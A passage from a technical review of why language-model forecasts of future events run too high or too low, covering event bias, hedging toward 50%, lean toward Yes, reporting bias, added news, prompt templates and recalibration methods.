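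The models in this study were overconfident mainly about events they considered likely. Their forecasts below 10% were fairly well calibrated, but events that Qwen3-32B considered almost certain happened only about half the time. GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated up to about 70%, and events to which it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than it predicted. This pattern would make forecasts too high on average, unless those in the middle of the range were too low. Lu does not report the mean signed error or the share of questions that resolved Yes, so the size of any overall bias is unknown.

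The direction of the error can also change with the prompt. Lu tried a second prompt that asked for a short film script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss, after the deadline, whether the event happened and what probability their models had given it. The prompt said that these models were never wrong. On the main set of 334 questions, the script prompt produced worse Brier scores than the direct prompt for eleven of the twelve models, and o3's score went from 0.135 to 0.199. Both Claude Sonnet models gave likely events too little probability, about 50% for events that happened about 80% of the time. The fictional setting may not be the cause, because the script prompt also limited the answer to 150 words and dropped the instruction to start from base rates.

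### Predicting what traders will do

In one task in *StakeBench*, Pei, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a trader's comment from Polymarket or Manifold, the market question and the trader's current position. The models had to predict whether the trader would switch sides, increase the position, reduce it or hold it over the next 48 hours. Holding, the status quo, was therefore a separate answer, not a Yes or a No.

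Traders held their positions in 47.6% of cases. On average, the models identified 22.9% of those cases correctly, slightly worse than the 25% they would get by choosing among the four answers at random.

That average includes several weak models that gave almost the same answer every time. Finance-Chat-7B, for instance, always predicted that the trader would switch sides, which only 6% did. Stronger models did better, but most still predicted too much change:

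| Model | Share of "hold" cases identified |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.5% |

When a trader held, GPT-5.5 predicted a change almost two-thirds of the time. Its overall accuracy was 28%, whereas always answering "hold" would have been right in nearly half of all cases.

The design of the task may explain part of this. Three of the four possible answers are changes, so a model that guesses at random will predict a change 75% of the time. The comments may also contain few clues, since a simple classifier that Pei and colleagues trained on the words of the comments did no better than chance. But if the comments contain few clues, the best strategy is to choose the most common answer, "hold". The models either lacked information about how often traders hold their positions or did not use it.

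### Newer models

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 60 invented scenarios. For example, they asked each model for the probability that a student passes an exam and, separately, for the probability that the student does not. The two answers should add up to 100%.

For 14 of the models, the average total was more than 100%. The excess was 4.2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.0 for GPT-5.4 and 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Two Claude models had average totals below 100%, by 5.1 points for Opus 4.6 and 7.7 points for Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it correctly and the discrepancy disappeared.

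Cho and Koshiyama describe the excess as optimism, but a positive score means that the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. This lean toward Yes may have nothing to do with a preference for good news or for change. For example, a model that gives 60% to success and 60% to failure scores +20, even though it favors neither outcome. A model that gives 70% to success and 15% to failure seems optimistic, but it scores −15, which counts as pessimism.

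The excess is also the sum of the errors in a model's two answers. For GPT-5.4, it averages about 5 points per answer, less than half of GPT-4o's error on the Metaculus questions. This comparison is rough because the invented scenarios have no outcomes to check the answers against, and the two errors could cancel.

Training can move this lean in either direction. The same study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with chat models built from them. The total was lower in the chat version for all five pairs of Qwen models and higher for all four pairs of Llama models. A lean toward Yes in one company's models is therefore weak evidence about another company's models.

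Results on real questions rarely show whether a model's probabilities are too high or too low. Li and colleagues break down the Brier score for a Claude Opus model on their Polymarket questions. For the most recent questions, the reliability term is 0.012, which corresponds to a typical calibration gap of about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.012), but the gaps could be in either direction. Douven likewise reports Brier scores and accuracy, but not signed errors. Nel's results for GPT-5.2 appear to lean toward Yes, but the prompt probably caused this.

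More evidence is available about accuracy, though the results depend heavily on the questions and on what the models could read. On 94 Manifold questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the average forecast of Douven's 15 models had a Brier score of 0.313. The models had no access to news, and answering 50% every time would have scored better. Bosse and colleagues got much better scores from models given the results of web research, though on different questions. Companies have since released stronger models, so the best systems can probably do better now.

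Two comparisons of o3 with human experts don't show which forecasts better, because the experts answered only some of the questions in each. On the first set of questions, the experts' mean score was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's 0.135 (lower is better). On a later set, the experts' mean was 0.122 and o3's was 0.138. Lu concludes that the experts were far ahead on the first set, but this is based on comparing the median of the experts' scores, 0.0225, with o3's mean.

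Models have been about as accurate as market prices in at least one large test. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports results for 1,367 Kalshi events, about three-quarters of them in sports, that resolved before 11 October 2025. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market price had 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. The expected calibration error was 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for the market, but these figures do not measure whether either overpredicted events.

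The models in that test also saw the market prices before they answered, so they may have inherited any bias in those prices. Suppose prices are 2 points too high on average and a model's own forecasts would be 10 points too high. If the model's final answer gives 80% weight to the price and 20% to its own estimate, the mean signed error is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036

An error of 3.6 points would hide most of the model's own bias, and almost half of that error would come from the traders. To measure the model's own bias, researchers need forecasts it made without seeing the price. Prophet Arena includes some for a sample of 100 events. The models were least accurate when they had neither prices nor news, but the comparison uses Brier scores, which don't show whether removing the prices raised or lowered the forecasts.

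## Other explanations for forecasts that are too high

Spiro's models put the probability of Yes 7 to 14 points too high on Metaculus questions. Event bias would produce that error, but so would habits unrelated to change. A model might pull every forecast toward 50%, favor the word Yes or high numbers, or expect things to turn out well. Researchers can test for these habits by rewording the questions or choosing questions with a different base rate, because each habit would affect the forecasts differently. Another explanation is that newspapers and other texts record events far more than non-events. This is less clearly an alternative to event bias, because it could be a cause of it.

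### Hedging toward 50%

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) argue in *AIA Forecaster* that language models hedge too much. In their example, a model gives 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%. They write that models often answer 95% even when the outcome is certain, in case something unexpected happens. They suspect that this caution comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

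On most question sets, hedging alone makes the average forecast too high. Suppose a model knows the true probability p of each event but reports a mixture of p and 50%:

forecast = a × p + (1 − a) × 0.5

Here a lies between 0 and 1, and a model with a = 1 does not hedge. If the true probabilities average to the base rate b, the average forecast is a × b + (1 − a) × 0.5. Subtracting b gives

mean signed error = (1 − a) × (0.5 − b)

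The error is positive when fewer than half of the questions resolve Yes and negative when more than half do. At Polymarket's base rate of 0.267, a model with a = 0.6 has a mean signed error of 0.4 × 0.233 = +0.093, which is within the range Spiro measured even though this model has no bias toward change. On a set where 75.4% of questions resolve Yes, a model with a = 0.8 has an error of 0.2 × (−0.254) = −0.051. The move from 85% to 60% in Alur and colleagues' example corresponds to an a of about 0.29, which would give an error of +0.17 on Polymarket.

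Forecasts near 50% offer another test, because hedging leaves a true probability of 50% where it is. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, uses a regression that separates direction from compression:

log odds of the event = c + d × (log odds of the forecast)

The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. A calibrated forecaster has c = 0 and d = 1. Forecasts that are too close to 50% give d above 1, and forecasts that are too high throughout give c below 0. With c = −0.5, for example, events that a model puts at 50% happen 38% of the time.

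In Spiro's data, events that the models put at about 50% usually happened less than half the time. Pure hedging would not produce this pattern, but a lack of information could. If a model answers 50% whenever it has no information about a question, the events in those questions will happen at their base rate, which is usually well below half.

The best evidence for hedging comes from a correction that Alur and colleagues applied to their own system. They multiplied the log odds of each forecast by √3, which moves 60% up to 67% and 30% down to 19%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076, with the largest gains from forecasts between 60% and 80%. Event bias cannot explain those gains, because the correction raised these forecasts, which would have made them worse if they were already too high.

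The hedging may come partly from averaging, because the system combines ten forecasts. Combined forecasts tend to be too moderate when each one lacks information that the others contain. Human forecasts have the same problem. Alur and colleagues found that the median forecasts of superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy, scored best with a multiplier of 1.72, close to √3.

Models also hedge more on some questions than on others. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* tended to be underconfident on questions drawn from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics, but overconfident on Polymarket questions. In Lu's study, events that GPT-4.1 gave a chance above 70% happened less often than it predicted, so moving those forecasts further from 50% would have made them worse.

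### Cancer trials, which usually finish

If models hedge, their forecasts should be too low wherever most questions resolve Yes. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) gave four models the registry records of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials and asked for the probability that each trial ran to completion rather than stopping early. The completion rate was 75.4%, and each model's average forecast was lower.

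| Model | Average forecast | Mean signed error | Value of a that would explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | −0.096 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | −0.081 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | −0.060 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | −0.040 | 0.84 |

DeepSeek was clearly not hedging, although hedging would produce the same signs. It answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, whereas a forecaster hedging with a = 0.68 would never answer below 16% or above 84%. Its average was too low because it too often answered with certainty that a trial had stopped.

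Event bias also fits the results. A trial already under way will finish unless something stops it, such as a shortage of patients, so completion is the status quo outcome and stopping early is the change. A model that overestimates change will therefore underestimate completion. A general lean toward Yes or toward high numbers would have made these forecasts too high, and so would optimism, since finishing a trial is usually better news than abandoning it. The results are evidence against these explanations, at least for these models and questions.

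The models may have been recalling many of these trials from training. When given a trial's design with its name and registry number removed, Claude returned the exact registry number for 69% of the trials. The models' memories were also skewed toward termination. Of the trials that Claude recalled as terminated, 30% had been completed, and for DeepSeek it was 53%. These false memories would lower the forecasts even if the models did not hedge, and they would be a form of event bias if models remember terminations more readily than completions. Fezzi also tested 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended, but she reports how well the models ranked those trials, not their average forecasts.

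### A preference for Yes, No or low numbers

Pratt and colleagues found that PaLM 2 gave probabilities that were too low both for events and for their opposites. They tested the model, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022, on events from the company's internal prediction market. For the 78 events open on 1 August 2022, the date from which the model had to forecast, its average probability was 25.3%. When Pratt and colleagues reworded each event as its opposite, the average was 60.4%. The two averages should add up to 100% but add up to about 86%, so PaLM 2 was about 7 points too low per answer.

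Averaging the two wordings removes this lean. The original questions give an average probability of 25.3%, and the reversed questions imply 39.7% for the same events. The midpoint is 32.5%, almost the same as the human market's average of 32.8%. PaLM 2's estimate of how much would happen therefore seems to have been similar to the traders', but the model expressed it in lower numbers.

Both were probably too high. The published Brier scores imply that about 20 of the 78 events (26%) happened. In the original wording, PaLM 2's average forecast was almost exactly right, because its preference for low numbers canceled an overestimate of about 7 points. Event bias or hedging (with *a* ≈ 0.72) could explain the overestimate. It could also be chance, since the standard error with 78 events is about 5 points.

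The bias also depends on the prompt. When Pratt and colleagues asked PaLM 2 to explain its reasoning before giving a number, its forecasts were consistently higher. Most events in the set did not happen, and they argue that the higher forecasts are why elaborate prompts gave worse Brier scores than a simple one.

Outside forecasting, models differ in whether they prefer to answer Yes or No. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short logic questions. A typical question states that someone will probably be at a party and asks whether it is true that the person might be there. Another version asks whether this is false, which changes the correct answer from Yes to No. Most models favored one of the two words regardless of the logic, some strongly preferring Yes and others No.

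To measure this, Hasan and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy separately on questions where Yes was correct and questions where No was correct, and used the lower of the two as its score. A model that always answers Yes scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat random guessing.

A preference for Yes is not a general property of language models. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun used survey-style questions about legal texts to test models for the human tendency to agree with any statement. Hasan and colleagues report that he instead found a lean toward No in English.

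The same model can show a preference for No or for Yes, depending on how researchers extract its answers. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3.8-27B judged 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. When the researchers used the model's internal probability for "yes" as the first word of its answer, it rejected both statements in 196 pairs and accepted both in 4. When the model instead stated its probability as a number, it rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47.

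None of these preferences involves a view about the future, but they still affect ordinary forecasting questions, most of which equate Yes with change.

### Optimism, and why failure is also an event

Optimism would raise forecasts of good outcomes and lower forecasts of bad ones. OptimismBench, a benchmark from Cho and Koshiyama, classifies 14 of 16 models as optimistic and two Claude models as pessimistic. But its score is the amount by which a model's probabilities of success and failure add up to more than 100%. This measures a lean toward whichever outcome the question names, as the reversed events of Pratt and colleagues do. It cannot detect optimism in a model whose two probabilities add up to 100%. A model that gives every student a 90% chance of passing and a 10% chance of failing scores zero, even if half of the students fail.

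Cho and Koshiyama also report average P(success) and average P(failure) separately for six models, from a pilot with five runs per question. Averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure) gives a single estimate of success and cancels the bias toward predicting that something happens.

| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 50.8% |
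| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 46.7% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51.3% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47.3% |

The scores span more than 20 points, but the combined estimates of the chance of success all lie between 46% and 51%. The estimates from Claude Haiku and Gemini Pro, both classified as optimists, are slightly lower than the one from Claude Sonnet, which is classified as a pessimist. Without real outcomes, nobody can tell whether any of these models is optimistic.

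A high probability of failure is not evidence against event bias, because failure can also be an event. In one scenario, a person has started exercising at home three times a week. Success means that they keep it up, which is the status quo, and failure means that they stop. In another, a clothing store considers selling online, and success means that the new channel becomes profitable, which is a change. An optimistic model would give too much probability to success in both scenarios, while a model with event bias would give too much to the person quitting and to the store making a profit online. Averaging all 60 scenarios in the benchmark mixes the two kinds, so the average doesn't show which bias a model has.

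A test for optimism needs real outcomes and a balance of good and bad changes, such as ceasefires and invasions. Optimism would make forecasts too high for ceasefires and too low for invasions, while event bias would make both too high.

On the benchmark, the score fell by 6 to 16 points from base model to chat model in the five Qwen pairs and rose by 15 to 41 points in the four Llama pairs. It rose by 54 points in one pair of Google's Gemma models. The two models in each pair share an architecture and initial training text, so the change in the lean toward the named outcome must come from later training. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Meta rewarded Llama for helpfulness while Alibaba put more weight on truthfulness in Qwen. The size of the change is uncertain for the two largest Llama models, whose base versions gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

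### Text that records events more than non-events

Language models learn about the world mainly from text, but how often people write about something doesn't always match how common it is. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They were writing about programs that extract facts from text, many of which used how often something is mentioned as a measure of how common it is. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats their example that newspapers mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. People also leave out what everyone knows, such as the fact that grass is green.

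Forecasts could also be too high because news coverage favors events that happen over those that don't. Suppose that 100 ministers come under pressure to resign and 5 do, and that newspapers print ten articles about each resignation but only one about each minister who stays. Resignations would then account for 50 of the 145 articles, or 34%. A model that used this share as the probability of resignation would forecast 34% instead of 5%.

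Researchers have found that models absorb reporting bias, at least in simpler settings. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models separate impossible events from possible ones fairly well but have more trouble separating unlikely events from likely ones. The proposed reason is that impossible events almost never appear in text, whereas unlikely ones appear more often than their real frequency warrants. The models scored the plausibility of sentences and made no forecasts, so the result is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

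Color has been the usual test case for reporting bias, because the right answer is easy to check. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that writers mention color less often for objects that have one typical color than for objects that come in many. Smaller models repeated such distortions. But in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked much larger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colors of objects. They concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

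It is unclear whether that carries over to events. A model can learn that bananas are yellow from a single encyclopedia entry, but few texts state how often ministers survive a scandal. But current models were also trained on election results, company registers and discussions of base rates, all of which record non-events. Showing that reporting bias raises forecasts would require training two otherwise identical models, one of them on text with many more reports of non-events, and comparing their predictions, which none of these studies did.

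### What added news does to a forecast

News articles in the prompt are much easier to vary than training text. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025. The models answered each question once without news and once with up to ten snippets published before the question opened.

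News changed overall accuracy very little. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.0% for GPT-5 and fell by 2 to 4 points, or three to six questions, for each of the other three models. The effect varied more by topic. Averaged over the four models, accuracy rose from 47% to 59% on finance and fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment. With 25 questions per topic, some of this variation is probably chance.

Some of the errors look like event bias. Without news, one model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines that such an increase was likely, it changed its answer to Yes. After reading about record highs, another model switched from No to Yes on whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June. But in a third example, a model switched from Yes to No. It had correctly predicted that applications to MATS, an academic program,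 would open in March, but changed its answer after reading news snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials.

Karkar and Chopra chose these examples to illustrate kinds of failure, so they cannot show which direction is more common. They do not report the average forecast or the number of Yes answers. The Brier scores do not help either, because some of them are impossible if the models' numbers were probabilities of Yes. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. Even if every correct answer was a bare 50% and every wrong one was completely certain, the score could not exceed

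0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34

The scoring must sometimes have treated confidence in No as a high probability of Yes, the same problem that affects Nel's Kalshi results.

Lu and Zhang came much closer to measuring a causal effect. They compared forecasts with and without real news. As a control for their study of fake news, they also had a language model write five balanced articles about each of their 500 questions and added these to the archive that the forecasting system searched. The questions and forecasting models stayed the same, so the added articles are the only systematic difference between the run with them and the run without them.

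The balanced articles raised the average forecast by 3.6 points for Qwen with the ordinary prompt, 7.0 points for Qwen with the base-rate prompt and 2.9 points for Hermes. Repeating a forecast without any new articles changed it by 6 points on average, but the changes went in both directions and largely cancel over 500 questions. Hedging, which moves forecasts toward 50%, does not explain the result for Qwen with the ordinary prompt, because the articles raised its average from 49% to about 53%.

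This is good evidence that adding news-like text can raise forecasts even when the text favors neither outcome. But both models are small, and the articles were balanced only in that the model writing them was told to be balanced. Each question also had only one wording, so the articles may have raised the probability the models gave to change, or just made the models more inclined to say Yes.

The number of articles also seems to matter. In Lu and Zhang's runs with real news only, the average forecast was 20% when the system kept no articles for a question and 46% when it kept three to five. This comparison is weaker evidence, because journalists write more about situations in which something may be about to happen. Stronger evidence comes from a variant in which Qwen read one article at a time, made a separate forecast after each, and took the median. Its Brier score improved from 0.250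 to 0.222, which Lu and Zhang attribute to removing the upward push from reading many articles together.

Other research suggests that models react too little to news. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built 1,613 pairs, each matching a Metaculus question with a headline published after the question opened. They tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared each model's change in forecast with the Metaculus crowd's. The models often moved in the same direction as the crowd but by much less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the crowd's change reflected everything that had happened since the question opened, while the model saw only one news item.

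The two findings are compatible. A model can respond too weakly to what an article reports and still raise its forecast just because there are articles on the subject. For example, "minister faces calls to resign" and "minister survives confidence vote" would both slightly raise its forecast that the minister will resign, although the second should lower it a lot.

News can still make forecasts much more accurate. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 64 live markets that closed within two weeks, so no outcome could have leaked. Its Brier score was 0.361 without search and 0.100 with it. They don't report the direction of the errors in either case, so it is unknown whether news raises the forecasts of strong systems more than it should.

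### A design that would isolate event bias

In most forecasting questions, Yes means change and change is unlikely, which makes event bias hard to identify. To separate the explanations, a researcher needs to vary both features. Varying the meaning of Yes requires two questions about each situation, such as "Will the minister leave office by 30 June?" and "Will the minister remain in office through 30 June?" Varying the likelihood of change requires including situations where change usually happens, such as announced mergers, about 84% of which go through.

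Suppose that change occurs in 20% of one group of situations and 80% of the other. Write y for the lean toward Yes, e for event bias and h for the error from hedging, which at these base rates is (1 − a) × 0.3. If the three simply add up, the mean signed errors are:

| Wording | Change occurs in 20% | Change occurs in 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes means change | y + e + h | y + e − h |
| Yes means the status quo | y − e − h | y − e + h |

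Adding the two errors in the top row, subtracting the two in the bottom row and dividing by four leaves e alone. Suppose the four errors are +0.15 and +0.03 in the top row and −0.05 and +0.07 in the bottom row. Then

e = (0.15 + 0.03 + 0.05 − 0.07) / 4 = 0.04

The same four numbers give a lean toward Yes of 0.05 and a hedging error of 0.06. A researcher who used only ordinary questions would have seen the +0.15 in the top left and could easily have attributed all of it to event bias, which accounts for only about a quarter of it.

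The existing evidence comes almost entirely from the left-hand column, where change is unlikely. Errors were positive on Spiro's Metaculus questions, which mostly belong in the top left, and negative on the cancer trials, which belong in the bottom left. A lean toward Yes would make both positive, so it cannot be the whole explanation, although the two sets of results come from different models and questions. Pratt and colleagues tested both wordings on the same events, but those events also belong in the left-hand column. Because e and h always appear together in that column, more data from it could not separate event bias from hedging.

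The design can also account for the other explanations. If each of the four groups contains equal numbers of good and bad changes, optimism cancels out of e, and comparing the good changes with the bad ones measures optimism. Repeating the whole test with balanced news articles would show whether news raises e or only y.

Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 64 points between questions that had the same meaning but expressed negation differently, so "remain in office" is safer than "not leave office". The model must also have had no chance to see the outcomes in training. With 400 independent situations, half in each column, the standard error of e would be at most about 2 points, just small enough to detect a bias of 4 points.

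## Correcting forecasts for base rates and the status quo

Developers can try to lower forecasts that run too high without knowing the cause. They can reword the prompt, ask for several estimates, adjust the number the model returns, or train the model on questions whose outcomes are known. Most tests of these corrections report only accuracy, so it is often unclear whether a correction reduced the bias toward predicting that events will happen or fixed a different problem.

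### The Metaculus template

Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments for bots, which are programs built on language models. It also enters bots of its own, nearly all with a prompt that has changed little since 2024. Metaculus (2026) reprinted this prompt in its analysis of the spring 2026 tournament. The prompt presents the task as a job interview for a professional forecaster. It supplies the question, some background, the resolution criteria, a news summary and today's date, and states that the criteria "have not yet been satisfied". Before giving a probability, the model must write down:

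1. the time left until the outcome is known
2. the status quo outcome if nothing changed
3. a scenario that results in No
4. a scenario that results in Yes

The prompt then adds that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly.

The time left matters because most events are less likely to happen in two months than in a year. The reminder about the criteria may keep a bot from mistaking an open question for a resolved one and submitting a near-certain forecast, an error that bot developers often report. The advice about the status quo does not mention Yes or No, so in principle it works whether the question's wording makes the status quo a Yes or a No.

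The same prompt produces very different results with different models. *Q1 AI Benchmark Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reports that Metaculus' bot based on OpenAI's o1 came first of 45 in early 2025, while its GPT-4o bot came 44th.

The prompt also doesn't prevent forecasts that are much too high. In *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (2025), Benjamin Wilson of Metaculus lists ten questions about China from the same tournament. DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of them, with an average forecast of 33%, but only one of the nine events happened. The model's mean signed error was therefore +0.22, compared with +0.11 for the bots as a group. It gave a 35% chance that China would seize Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef, by the end of March, while professional forecasters gave 2%. Nine questions on one country are too few to measure a general bias, and the forecasts might have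 been higher without the prompt's advice about the status quo.

### Testing the wording

Wilson used the template as the control in an automated search for better prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 25 prompts, a program scored them on 112 Metaculus questions, and Gemini then altered and combined the best ones until the program had tested 100 prompts. On 230 new questions, GPT-4.1 scored 21.5 with the best new prompt and 15.0 with the template, on a scale where always answering 50% scores zero. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.1 with the better of two new prompts and 20.3 with the template. The margins of error overlap for both models. The new prompts differ from the template in many ways, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the status quo sentence.

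Wilson scored forecasts against the Metaculus community's forecast instead of the outcome because the questions were still open. If the community overestimates the chance of events, this method favors prompts that do the same. In *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of its own and others' research, Metaculus (2026) reports that the optimized GPT-4.1 prompt later did worse than the original in a live tournament. Over about 350 questions, the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the original averaged 4.71.

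*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested smaller prompt changes on four models and 100 ForecastBench questions. It compared a prompt that asked only for a probability with 37 variants, most of which added a single idea. Two variants concerned base rates. "Base Rate First" asked for the historical frequency of similar events, and "Frequency-Based Reasoning" asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

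| Prompt | Average forecast | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 45.3% | – | – |
| Base Rate First | 42.8% | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | 42.7% | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 | +0.025 |

The gains from the two base-rate prompts were statistically significant only in the simpler analysis, which did not account for the same questions and models appearing many times. The harm from "Bayesian Reasoning", a prompt to start from a prior probability and update it, was significant in both analyses.

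Lower forecasts alone probably don't explain the gains. If a prompt lowers every forecast by d, and the forecasts were too high by m on average, the Brier score improves by

2dm − d²

With d = 0.025, an improvement of 0.011 requires m to be about 0.23, so the original forecasts would have had to be 23 points too high. More likely, the prompt lowered some forecasts much more than others, and often lowered the right ones most. A second experiment combined the two base-rate prompts. The average forecast was only 38.4%, but accuracy was not significantly better than with the bare request.

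No prompt in the study is named for the status quo, and neither study compared the Metaculus template with and without its status quo sentence. The sentence's effect is therefore still unknown after about two years of use. A useful test would run both versions of the template on questions worded both ways, such as "will the minister leave?" and "will the minister stay?", because a sentence that merely pushes models toward No would lower the forecasts for both.

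### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a judgment by averaging several guesses. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026) tested whether this works for models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each model gave either a single estimate or five estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged. The study covered several known biases.

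Of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed an effect in either direction, though not all 45 compared the two formats. The largest effect was harmful. Jhang told a model that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b about 10 points further from 100%, but moved Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer.

The study also included textbook base-rate problems. For example, if a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false positive for 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having the condition. Most models came close to the right answers when asked for a single estimate. Asking for five estimates increased the average error by 1.0 point for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, and slightly reduced it for GPT-6.1 Sol. These models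 can evidently use a base rate when the problem states it. Forecasting questions rarely state one, so the model has to choose a reference class and find or estimate the rate.

Jhang also asked how likely one of two options was to be better for a person. One version of the question labeled that option as the person's current arrangement, and another gave that label to the alternative. Both versions described the current arrangement as random. No test confirmed that the label had an effect, but these questions concern which option is better, not whether anything will change.

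In a follow-up, Jhang tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. Asking for weights made the estimates worse, increasing three measures of error by 2 to 4 points, while using the weights changed those measures by less than 0.1.

Five estimates in one answer are not independent, because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. Separate runs avoid this. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) ran a forecasting system five times on each question and averaged the log odds. The average scored 1.2 points higher than a single run on the Brier Index, defined as 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better. Averaging reduces random variation between runs, but it can't remove a bias they share, such as estimates that are all too high.

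### Adjusting the number

A developer with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can leave the model alone and correct its answers. The usual method is logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling:

logit(p′) = α + β × logit(p)

Here p is the model's forecast, p′ is the corrected forecast, and logit means log odds. A slope β above 1 corrects hedging, a slope below 1 corrects overconfidence, and the intercept α corrects a tilt toward Yes or No.

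With α = −0.6 and β = 1, the correction multiplies the odds of Yes by e^−0.6, or about 0.55. A forecast of 50% has odds of 1, which become 0.55. The corrected probability is 0.55 / 1.55 = 35%. Alur and colleagues used a multiplier of √3, which is equivalent to α = 0 and β = 1.73.

| Original forecast | Corrected for tilt (α = −0.6, β = 1) | Corrected for hedging (α = 0, β = 1.73) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 8% |
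| 50% | 35% | 50% |
| 90% | 83% | 98% |

Both corrections lower a forecast of 20%, but they move a forecast of 90% in opposite directions. A developer with only low forecasts to learn from would struggle to tell which correction the model needs.

Developers usually choose α and β by fitting a logistic regression of past outcomes on past forecasts. This makes the average corrected forecast equal to the share of those questions that resolved Yes, whether the original error came from event bias, a lean toward the word Yes or an unlucky set of questions. Because the mean error on those questions will be zero whether or not the correction works, developers have to test it on other questions.

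Metaculus reports that recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on binary questions from the first two quarters of 2025 and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant. Removing a constant error of m improves the Brier score by m², so removing an error of about 13 percentage points would produce a gain of 0.016. That error is similar to the one Spiro measured for GPT-4o, but correcting hedging or overconfidence could produce the same gain. The fitted values of α and β would distinguish these explanations.

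Recalibrating only the model's forecasts can also make comparisons with people unfair. Metaculus describes a system whose Brier score on 177 questions improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 after recalibration, which put it ahead of the human crowd's unrecalibrated score of 0.0952.

A correction may also become outdated when the model changes. One developer in the early 2025 tournament told Wilson and Bash that newer models seemed better calibrated, so manually correcting the models' forecasts could make them worse.

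### Caps and explicit base rates

Many bots also cap their forecasts, for example by changing anything above 95% to 95% and anything below 5% to 5%. Tournament scores depend on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so a confident mistake lowers the score sharply. Capping a 99% forecast at 95% lowers the score by about 4 points when the forecast is right and raises it by about 161 points when it is wrong. The cap therefore raises the average score if more than about one in 40 such forecasts is wrong, which can easily happen if a bot misreads questions or relies on old news.

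Restricting forecasts to a fixed range does not correct event bias, and the lower limit can make the bias worse. If a bot correctly gives 1% to each of 100 unlikely events, a lower limit of 5% raises its mean signed error from zero to +0.04.

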